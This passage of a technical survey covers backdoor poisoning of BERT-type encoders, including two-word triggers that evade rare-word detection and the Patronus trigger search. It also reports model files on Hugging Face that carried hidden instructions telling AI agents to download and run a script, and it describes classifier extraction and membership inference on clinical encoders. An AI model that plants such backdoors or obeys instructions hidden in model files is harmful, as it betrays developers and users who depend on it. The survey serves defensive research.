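Li, Song and colleagues argued in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) that earlier backdoors faded because they sat mostly in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. The researchers planted theirs in the lower layers as well. They then fine-tuned BERT with a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the usual maximum, and put one trigger in each text.

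On SST-2 the backdoor flipped 56.5% of labels, compared with 18.0% for a version of Kurita and colleagues' method and 8.9% for a clean model. The comparison is a little unfair because Li, Song and colleagues left out the older method's step for preparing the trigger's embedding, which had made that method more durable. Accuracy on normal text was 89.5%, three points below the clean model, so this backdoor is easier to notice, though harder to remove. On IMDB's long reviews, with one trigger in about 230 words, it flipped 44.0% of labels.

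In a layer-by-layer analysis of the fine-tuned network, the [CLS] vector reacted to the trigger in the lower layers, and the effect weakened only in the top few. This supports the explanation that a backdoor survives in weights that fine-tuning on the new task does not change.

### From one task to any task

The attackers in these experiments had to guess what the user would build. Two papers from 2021 removed the need to guess by connecting the trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a label: *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) and *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues).

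The classification layer's only input is the [CLS] vector, so if every text with the trigger produces the same vector, the layer gives them all the same label, regardless of their content or the task. The attacker can't know in advance which label this will be, because the user trains the layer later, but can find out by sending the finished classifier a few messages containing the trigger. Planting several triggers with different vectors improves the chance that one of them gives the label the attacker wants, though that chance is lower when the task has many labels.

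Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned altered versions of BERT and RoBERTa on sentiment, toxicity and spam. Their triggers succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases, and scores on normal text stayed within 0.4 points of the clean models' scores. However, they fine-tuned five times with different random seeds and reported the best result for each label. A real attacker would have to attack whichever classifier the user trained.

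Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) independently tested both methods in *Patronus* and found less dramatic results. They altered BERT by both methods, fine-tuned it on nine tasks and measured how often the attack succeeded. The rates for clean BERT are above zero, probably because ordinary mistakes also count as successes.

| Task | Clean BERT | Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' method | Shen and colleagues' method |
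|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8.0 | 75.9 | 99.6 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 25.3 | 74.5 | 100.0 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 9.3 | 11.2 | 99.7 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 12.1 | 23.8 | 95.4 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 30.9 | 87.9 | 100.0 |
| Twitter posts | 7.4 | 26.9 | 99.7 |
| Enron (spam) | 0.4 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 4.1 | 40.9 | 98.1 |
| AG News (topic) | 5.6 | 34.8 | 91.4 |

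Shen and colleagues' method therefore carries over from one checkpoint to many kinds of classifier, with Enron again the exception. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' method carries over only in part, and it barely works on IMDB. Results for image encoders are also uneven. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier backdoors often fail when users fine-tune the whole network, while a newer one survives and standard defences can't fully remove it.

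### Looking for rare words that force one label

Kurita and colleagues proposed a defence that uses a weakness in their own attack. A trigger has to be rare, because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and fine-tuning would overwrite the word's effect. But an ordinary rare word should not decide the label of every text it appears in, so one that does is suspect.

1. The developer inserts each word of the vocabulary, one at a time, into a sample of texts and measures the flip rate.
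2. The developer counts how often each word occurs in a large ordinary corpus, such as a collection of books.
3. Words that are rare but have a very high flip rate are suspects.

The triggers stood out clearly from other rare words on the film-review and toxicity classifiers, but were harder to distinguish on the spam classifier, where the backdoor worked less well. The search needs a finished classifier because flip rates require labels, but it doesn't need access to the weights.

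A two-word trigger evades this search. Li, Song and colleagues trained a backdoor to react to "cf" and "bb" together but not to either alone. It still flipped 54.5% of labels on SST-2, and neither word stood out in the word-by-word test. Testing each of BERT's 30,000 tokens on 100 short texts takes 3 million classifications, which would cost about $24 at the rate Valdes Gonzalez measured for BERT. Testing every ordered pair takes 90 billion classifications and would cost about $720,000.

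### Checking where the weights came from

A developer can avoid many altered checkpoints without analysing them. Kurita and colleagues describe how an attacker might distribute one as a copy of a well-known model on another site, or as a new model specialised for some field. Developers can detect altered copies with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. If the original publisher posts the hash of its BERT weights, anyone can check that a download from elsewhere is the same file.

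A specialised model from an unfamiliar uploader has no original to compare it with. A matching hash only shows that the file is the one the publisher released, so the developer still has to trust the publisher and the site. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year research programme by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes how security researchers at the company Wiz gained unauthorised access to models on Hugging Face through weak separation between customers. An intruder with that kind of access might replace both a file and the hash beside it, so a hash is more useful if it comes from a separate source.

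### How Patronus searches for triggers

Earlier detectors of transferable backdoors, such as LMSanitator, look for the unusual output vectors that triggers produce in the pretrained encoder. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts those vectors, so vectors recorded before fine-tuning may not match those in the finished classifier. The trigger words stay the same, so Patronus tries to recover them from the encoder alone, before it is fine-tuned for any task.

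A transferable backdoor's trigger moves a text's vector far from its original position and makes the vectors of unrelated texts nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues measured these effects in BERT with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Comparison | Clean BERT | BERT with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Different texts, all with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
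| Different texts, none with the trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The search looks for words with this effect.

1. The program picks eight random words and inserts each into a set of clean texts.
2. It runs the texts through the encoder and computes a loss. The loss is low when texts with the same inserted word have similar vectors, and when texts with different words, or none, have different vectors.
3. It replaces each candidate t with the vocabulary word w that gives the lowest value of (e_w − e_t) · ∇L, where e stands for a word's embedding and ∇L for the gradient of the loss at e_t. This estimates how much the swap would change the loss, so the program doesn't have to run the encoder for every word. A slower version keeps several of the best combinations instead of one.
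4. After repeating these steps, it checks each candidate. It reports a trigger if the similarity between texts with and without the word is below 0.4 and the similarity among different texts with the word is above 0.9.
5. It removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and searches again.

For triggers that WordPiece splits into pieces, the program searches a list of 7,000 whole words, so that it doesn't assemble meaningless combinations.

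The developer can then block inputs that contain the triggers, or retrain the model. One way to retrain it is to add the triggers to the labelled texts during fine-tuning while keeping the correct labels. The other is to train the encoder to give a text the same vector with and without the trigger.

### Patronus's results

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 15 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For the main detection test, they built 436 backdoored models from eight model families, and Patronus detected 435 of them by finding at least one trigger. The paper's headline recall of at least 98.3% is the average for DeBERTa, the only family in which Patronus missed a model.

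Finding every trigger is harder. After five rounds of searching, the slower version found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words made up of several tokens. The search took 24 minutes to just over an hour per model. At its most thorough setting, LMSanitator found 90% to 93% of single-token triggers and took up to three and a half hours per model.

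Patronus raised no alarm on any of the 15 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Anyone scanning thousands of checkpoints, nearly all harmless, would need a much tighter bound.

The retraining test covered nine tasks with BERT. Against the version of Shen and colleagues' attack in the table above, retraining during fine-tuning lowered the success rate to between 1.0% and 31.1%, at most 3.8 points above the clean model's rate on any task. Accuracy on normal text fell by at most 0.7 points. Other defences did much worse against the same attack. On SST-2, deleting words that make a text less fluent left the success rate at 58.0% and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had considered pruning, which removes parts of the network, promising, but it left the success rate at 59.9%.

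Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Patronus works and train the backdoor to hide one of the signs it looks for. In most cases this broke the backdoor, but Shen and colleagues' backdoor still worked when different triggers were trained to produce similar vectors. Patronus found about 92% of those triggers overall, and on the four tasks checked, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 62–100% to about 8% or less.

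### What Patronus assumes

The defender needs the weights to run this search, so a customer who uses a classifier through a website can't do it. The defender also needs some clean text, but it doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. When Zhao and colleagues used news articles to search for backdoors trained on Wikipedia, recall stayed between 83% and 88%.

The larger assumption is that the trigger is a fixed word that leads to a fixed vector. The tests covered only the two transferable kinds of backdoor. A backdoor for one known task, like Kurita and colleagues', need not give every triggered text the same vector, and the tests don't show whether Patronus would find one. It is also unclear how the search would handle two separate words that trigger the backdoor only when they appear together. A trigger could even be a style of writing, such as that of the Bible. Zhao and colleagues reply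 that rewriting a text in such a style changes so many words that simpler checks would catch it, but that may not deter an attacker whose message can read strangely.

Reese and colleagues are more cautious about removal in general, because removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remained an unsolved problem in their programme. Searching for triggers was arguably their most successful way to detect backdoors, and it worked better on larger models. But their detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts from their training data, because these shortcuts can behave much like planted triggers. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors score well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear how well they would find backdoors made by real attackers.

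Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger and worked on models with up to 14 billion weights. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner is for causal models, so it doesn't cover encoders such as BERT.

### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

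The evidence for trained-in backdoors comes from researchers. Shen and colleagues uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face and reported it, and the company confirmed the threat. Other researchers demonstrated PoisonGPT, a tampered causal model that they offered under a name resembling a real publisher's. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, which is only moderately reassuring because the detectors miss some backdoors.

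Attackers use model files to spread ordinary malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were LLMs in a format for running models on one's own computer. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, and three contained hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script. None of the malicious behaviour had been trained into the weights, and the scan would not have found a trained-in backdoor because it looked for this kind of tampering in the files.

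KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. The German site also compared hashes and found one of the files still available on Ollama, another download service. Comparing hashes works only for files already identified as malicious.

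## Copying a classifier and recovering its training text

An attacker can use an unaltered public checkpoint to copy a private classifier, which is called model extraction. Many companies sell access to a classifier and keep its weights private, but the classifier may have started from a checkpoint that anyone can download. A customer can send it many texts and fine-tune the same checkpoint on those texts and the classifier's answers, which produces a close copy. Separately, if an organisation pretrains an encoder on private text, such as hospital notes, and releases the weights, other people may be able to learn something about the text from them.

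### Copying a classifier through its answers

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on four tasks and then copied each classifier without using its training data. They sent each one either random sequences of words or Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned the public BERT-large on its answers. The makers of FineWeb-Edu built their encoder in much the same way.

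Answers to nonsensical queries were enough to train a good copy. For example, the film-review classifier gave "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration" an 85% probability of being positive. The table gives accuracy on real test texts (F1 for SQuAD). BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The costs are estimated from Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Queries | Cost |
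|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 67,349 | $62 |
| MNLI (inference) | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 392,702 | $388 |
| SQuAD (finding answers) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 87,599 | $115 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 76.1 | – | 66.8 | 9,427 | $5 |

Training on random words failed for BoolQ. With 50 times as many Wikipedia queries, at a cost of $516, the BoolQ copy reached 72.7%.

On SST-2, the Wikipedia copy gave the same label as the original for 94.9% of reviews. Because there are only two labels, this figure and the two accuracies imply that the copy repeated about three-quarters of the original's errors. Some of that overlap would occur even without copying, since separately trained classifiers tend to misclassify the same hard sentences.

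An attacker has to choose queries more carefully when the classifier takes pairs of texts. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI classifier almost never predicted "entailment", and the copy reached only 52.0%. When the two sentences had the same words in a different order, the classifier predicted "entailment" most of the time, which is the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. Making the second sentence by replacing three words of the first gave a balanced mix of predictions and a much better copy.

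A copied classifier is less accurate than one trained on a large set of real labels. Krishna and colleagues trained the MNLI classifier on a tenth of its labelled pairs, about 39,000, and it scored 81.9%. Their best copy scored 79.7% after almost two million queries, which would cost about $1,900. For sentiment, the copy was about as accurate as a classifier trained on 10% to 20% of the labelled reviews.

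### What the pretrained checkpoint contributes

Pretraining lets an encoder learn a task from few labels, and it also lets a copy learn from poor queries. Krishna and colleagues tested this with QANet, a small question-answering network with no pretrained encoder. When trained on SQuAD's real questions with BERT's answers, QANet scored 79.5, almost the same as when trained with the correct answers. When trained on the Wikipedia queries, it scored 58.9, a drop of more than 20 points, while the BERT copy lost 4.5 points.

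The attacker doesn't need to know which checkpoint the owner used. Starting from XLNet, another pretrained model, gave a better copy of the BERT question-answering system than starting from BERT did (89.2 against 86.1). When the original used BERT-base, starting from BERT-large also gave a slightly better copy than starting from BERT-base.

If the owner froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer, the attacker may be able to calculate that layer exactly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, lists this among the early forms of model stealing. For two labels a and b, the returned probabilities satisfy

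log p_a − log p_b = (W_a − W_b) · C

where W_a and W_b are rows of the classification layer and C is the [CLS] vector. The attacker can compute C with the public encoder, so each query gives one linear equation. In BERT-base, 768 suitable queries determine the 768 unknown differences between the rows. Fine-tuning the whole encoder prevents this calculation because the attacker no longer knows C.

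### Using the copy to attack the original

An attacker has full access to the copy and can search it for adversarial examples without sending the owner any suspicious queries. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied BERT classifiers for two sentiment and two topic datasets, using real reviews or news stories as queries. The cheapest copy took 7,098 queries, cost about $7 and scored 88.2%, compared with 97.1% for the original. The other three copies scored within four points of their originals.

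They then altered texts until the copy misclassified them and tested these texts on the original. The best attack, which used the copy's gradients to choose words and then misspelt them, fooled the original in 36% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset. Three attacks that did not use gradients succeeded in 16% to 53% of cases.

It is unclear how much of this success came from copying. On AG News, the gradient attack fooled the original 47.5% of the time. In Yuan and colleagues' study, adversarial examples transferred between BERT-type classifiers 39.6% of the time on the same dataset, without any copying. The two teams used different attacks, so the comparison is rough. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) reports that a copy can also be a starting point for inferring private information.

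### Defences against copying

Returning only the label, without probabilities, is a weak defence against copying. Krishna and colleagues' copies trained on labels alone scored 91.3% on SST-2 and 77.1% on MNLI, less than a point below the copies trained on probabilities.

Adding random noise to the probabilities a classifier returns can hurt its owner more than the attacker. With the heaviest noise He and colleagues tried, the AG News classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%, while the copy still reached 89.0%. The noise probably averages out over the 112,000 answers used to train the copy, but every ordinary customer gets a noisy answer.

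Krishna and colleagues tried two other defences:

1. **Detecting strange queries.** A second classifier distinguished real MNLI texts from nonsense with at least 99% accuracy, or 87% when the nonsense consisted of real texts with shuffled words. The owner could then return random answers to nonsense. This doesn't stop an attacker who has real texts, such as the reviews He and colleagues used.
2. **Planting wrong answers.** The owner returns a wrong answer to 0.1% of queries and keeps a list of them. A copy of the MNLI classifier repeated 52.8% of these errors after three passes over the data and 87.2% after ten, while a copy trained on unaltered answers matched 2.8%. This can show that someone copied the classifier, but only if the owner can query the copy. An attacker can also remove the evidence by making a copy of the copy.

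Later work looks for copying across all of a customer's requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look harmless on its own, while evidence of copying builds up over many queries.

Most extraction research now concerns LLMs, and the same weaknesses remain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences against copying a model from its text answers. Two detectors recognised an attack that generated its own questions from templates, but they could barely tell ordinary use from questions taken from existing datasets. Hidden signals in the answers did not reliably carry over to the copies, a worse result than Krishna and colleagues got with planted errors.

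Companies face this attack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods reduced the data collected by 90% to 99%. These campaigns targeted general abilities such as reasoning, but copying a narrow classifier takes far fewer queries.

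### Trying to recover patients' conditions

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested whether a hospital could safely release an encoder pretrained on its records. They continued BERT's masked pretraining on MIMIC-III, a collection of 1.25 million hospital notes from 46,520 patients. The collection has placeholders instead of names, so they inserted invented ones. They then filled a patient's name into the sentence "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with [MASK]" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted the gap. ("Yo" stands for "year-old", and the training text contained no digits.)

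The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Random guessing gives 0.5. Lehman and colleagues took the list of conditions either from the diagnostic codes in the records or from the text of the notes.

| Method | Conditions from codes | Conditions from notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank conditions by how common they are, ignoring the patient | 0.926 | 0.933 |
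| BERT-base trained on the notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| The same, with the patient's name before every training sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT-base trained only on sentences like the test sentence | 0.614 | 0.784 |

The encoder did better than guessing, but an attacker would do much better by assuming every patient has the most common conditions. Even the encoder trained on sentences almost identical to the test did worse than that. A classifier trained on the encoder's [CLS] vectors reached 0.917 with the name and condition and 0.932 with the condition alone, so including the name didn't help.

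In another test, Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 short texts from the encoder trained with names before every sentence, and ranked the names in them by comparing its predictions with those of ordinary BERT. Of the top 100 names, 84 belonged to patients, compared with 16 for the encoder trained on normal notes. But only 4% of the sentences containing a patient's name also mentioned a condition that patient had. They concluded that recovering patient data is not trivial, but still advised researchers to release only encoders trained on text without identifying details.

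### Confirming that a text was in the training data

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) used Lehman and colleagues' encoders to study membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a passage from a medical note tries to determine whether the encoder trained on it. This can be harmful even though the attacker learns no new text, because, as *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* explains, being in the training data of a model for cancer patients reveals that a person has cancer.

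Earlier attempts assumed that a low loss on a passage meant the encoder had trained on it. But a routine passage has a low loss in any medical encoder, and an unusual one has a high loss even after training. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore compared the encoder with a reference model that had not trained on the notes:

L(s) = E(s; target) − E(s; reference)

E(s) is the model's masked-word loss on the passage s, averaged over several random choices of which 15% of tokens to hide. The attacker guesses that s was in the training data if L(s) is below a threshold.

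Suppose a routine passage from outside the training data has a loss of 0.8 under the target and 0.9 under the reference, and an unusual passage from the training data has losses of 2.0 and 3.5. An attacker who uses only the target's loss picks the routine passage. Subtracting the reference's loss from the target's gives −0.1 for the routine passage and −1.5 for the unusual one, so the attacker correctly picks the unusual one.

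Here the AUC is the chance that a passage from the training data looks more like training data than one from outside it.

| Test on BERT-base | Loss alone | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of 20 to 60 tokens | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Passages of 10 to 20 tokens | 0.516 | 0.830 |
| All passages from one patient together | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Passages, with names before every training sentence | 0.561 | 0.960 |

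The reference model in the table was trained on medical research papers, but the ordinary public BERT worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.883 on the longer passages. An attacker therefore needs no private data to build the reference model.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of passages that were not in the training data, the attack found 79.2% of the training passages, compared with 15.6% for loss alone. About 89% of the flags were correct, but half of the passages tested came from the training data. If only 1% had come from it, about 7% of the flags would have been correct. Combining all of a patient's passages makes the attack much more reliable.

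### Why the two answers differ

The last row of the table comes from the same encoder that Lehman and colleagues trained with names before every sentence. The encoder contains clear traces of the notes, since an attacker could recognise its training passages with an AUC of 0.960. But an attacker could recover a patient's conditions from the name with an AUC of at most 0.616.

An attacker who already has a whole passage can confirm that it was in the training text by adding up small differences in probability over many words. Recovering a patient's condition is harder, because the attacker supplies only a name, in a sentence that may never have appeared in the notes, and the right condition must rank above thousands of others. Only 0.3% of sentences in the original notes contained a patient's surname, so BERT also had little chance to connect names with conditions.

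Fine-tuned classifiers return labels instead of predicted words, which gives an attacker less information. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) tested membership inference on BERT-type classifiers in several languages. The attack was right 50% of the time in French, no better than guessing, and 51% to 54% in Spanish and Italian. Leakage grew as the classifiers overfitted. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports a membership inference AUC of 0.71 for a deliberately overfitted classifier of cancer notes. The AUC was 0.55 for a copy trained on that classifier's outputs for other notes, but the copy had learned to give the same output for everything, so this doesn't show that copying protects privacy.

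### Why a gap-filling model gives up less text

A causal model can continue a passage one token at a time, and each recovered token helps it predict the next. An attacker who knows the start of a memorised document may therefore recover the rest. A masked model needs most of the text already in place, and it may fill a long gap with mismatched words, as in the "new angeles" example.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) describes three earlier attempts to extract names and similar details from BERT as failures. Wang and Asokan tested LLaDA and Dream, which are much larger than BERT and write text by filling in masks over many steps. They fine-tuned these models, and the causal model LLaMA 2, on 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows the percentage of email addresses each model reproduced exactly.

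| Model | Given the text before the address | Same, with 16 guesses ranked using the text after it | Given everything except the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (causal, 7 billion weights) | 35.9 | 49.9 | – |
| LLaDA (gap-filling, 8 billion) | 16.3 | 23.4 | 40.5 |
| Dream (gap-filling, 7 billion) | 2.9 | 4.7 | 10.8 |

The causal model leaked the most overall. But LLaDA recovered 40.5% of addresses when the attacker had the emails with only the addresses blacked out, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. Removing names from a published document may therefore offer little protection if someone can also query a gap-filling model trained on the full version. This is consistent with the failures with BERT, which is far smaller.

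Gap-filling models still rarely reproduce whole passages. LLaDA recovered 56% of the hidden tokens when half the tokens in 100-token passages were hidden at random, but it restored only 0.4% of the passages completely.

A causal model trained on clinical notes leaked much more text than BERT did in Lehman and colleagues' test. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on 378,000 notes from family doctors. Given a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, the model reproduced passages from that patient's notes in 95.9% of attempts. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases found in many records. Given only public facts such as age and occupation, it reproduced very little. The left-to-right design accounts for only part of the difference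 from BERT, because the model had about 80 times as many weights as BERT-base and the notes included identifying details.

The safest defence is to keep private details out of the training text. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* replaces identifying details with substitutes before training and reports that the models remain useful. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the weights and, unlike removing names, gives a mathematical guarantee. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) found that clinical models trained this way could still improve on medical tasks while leaking little. It also found that masked models leaked less than causal ones, but its tests did not use a reference model. Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that tests without one can miss most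 of the leakage from a masked model.
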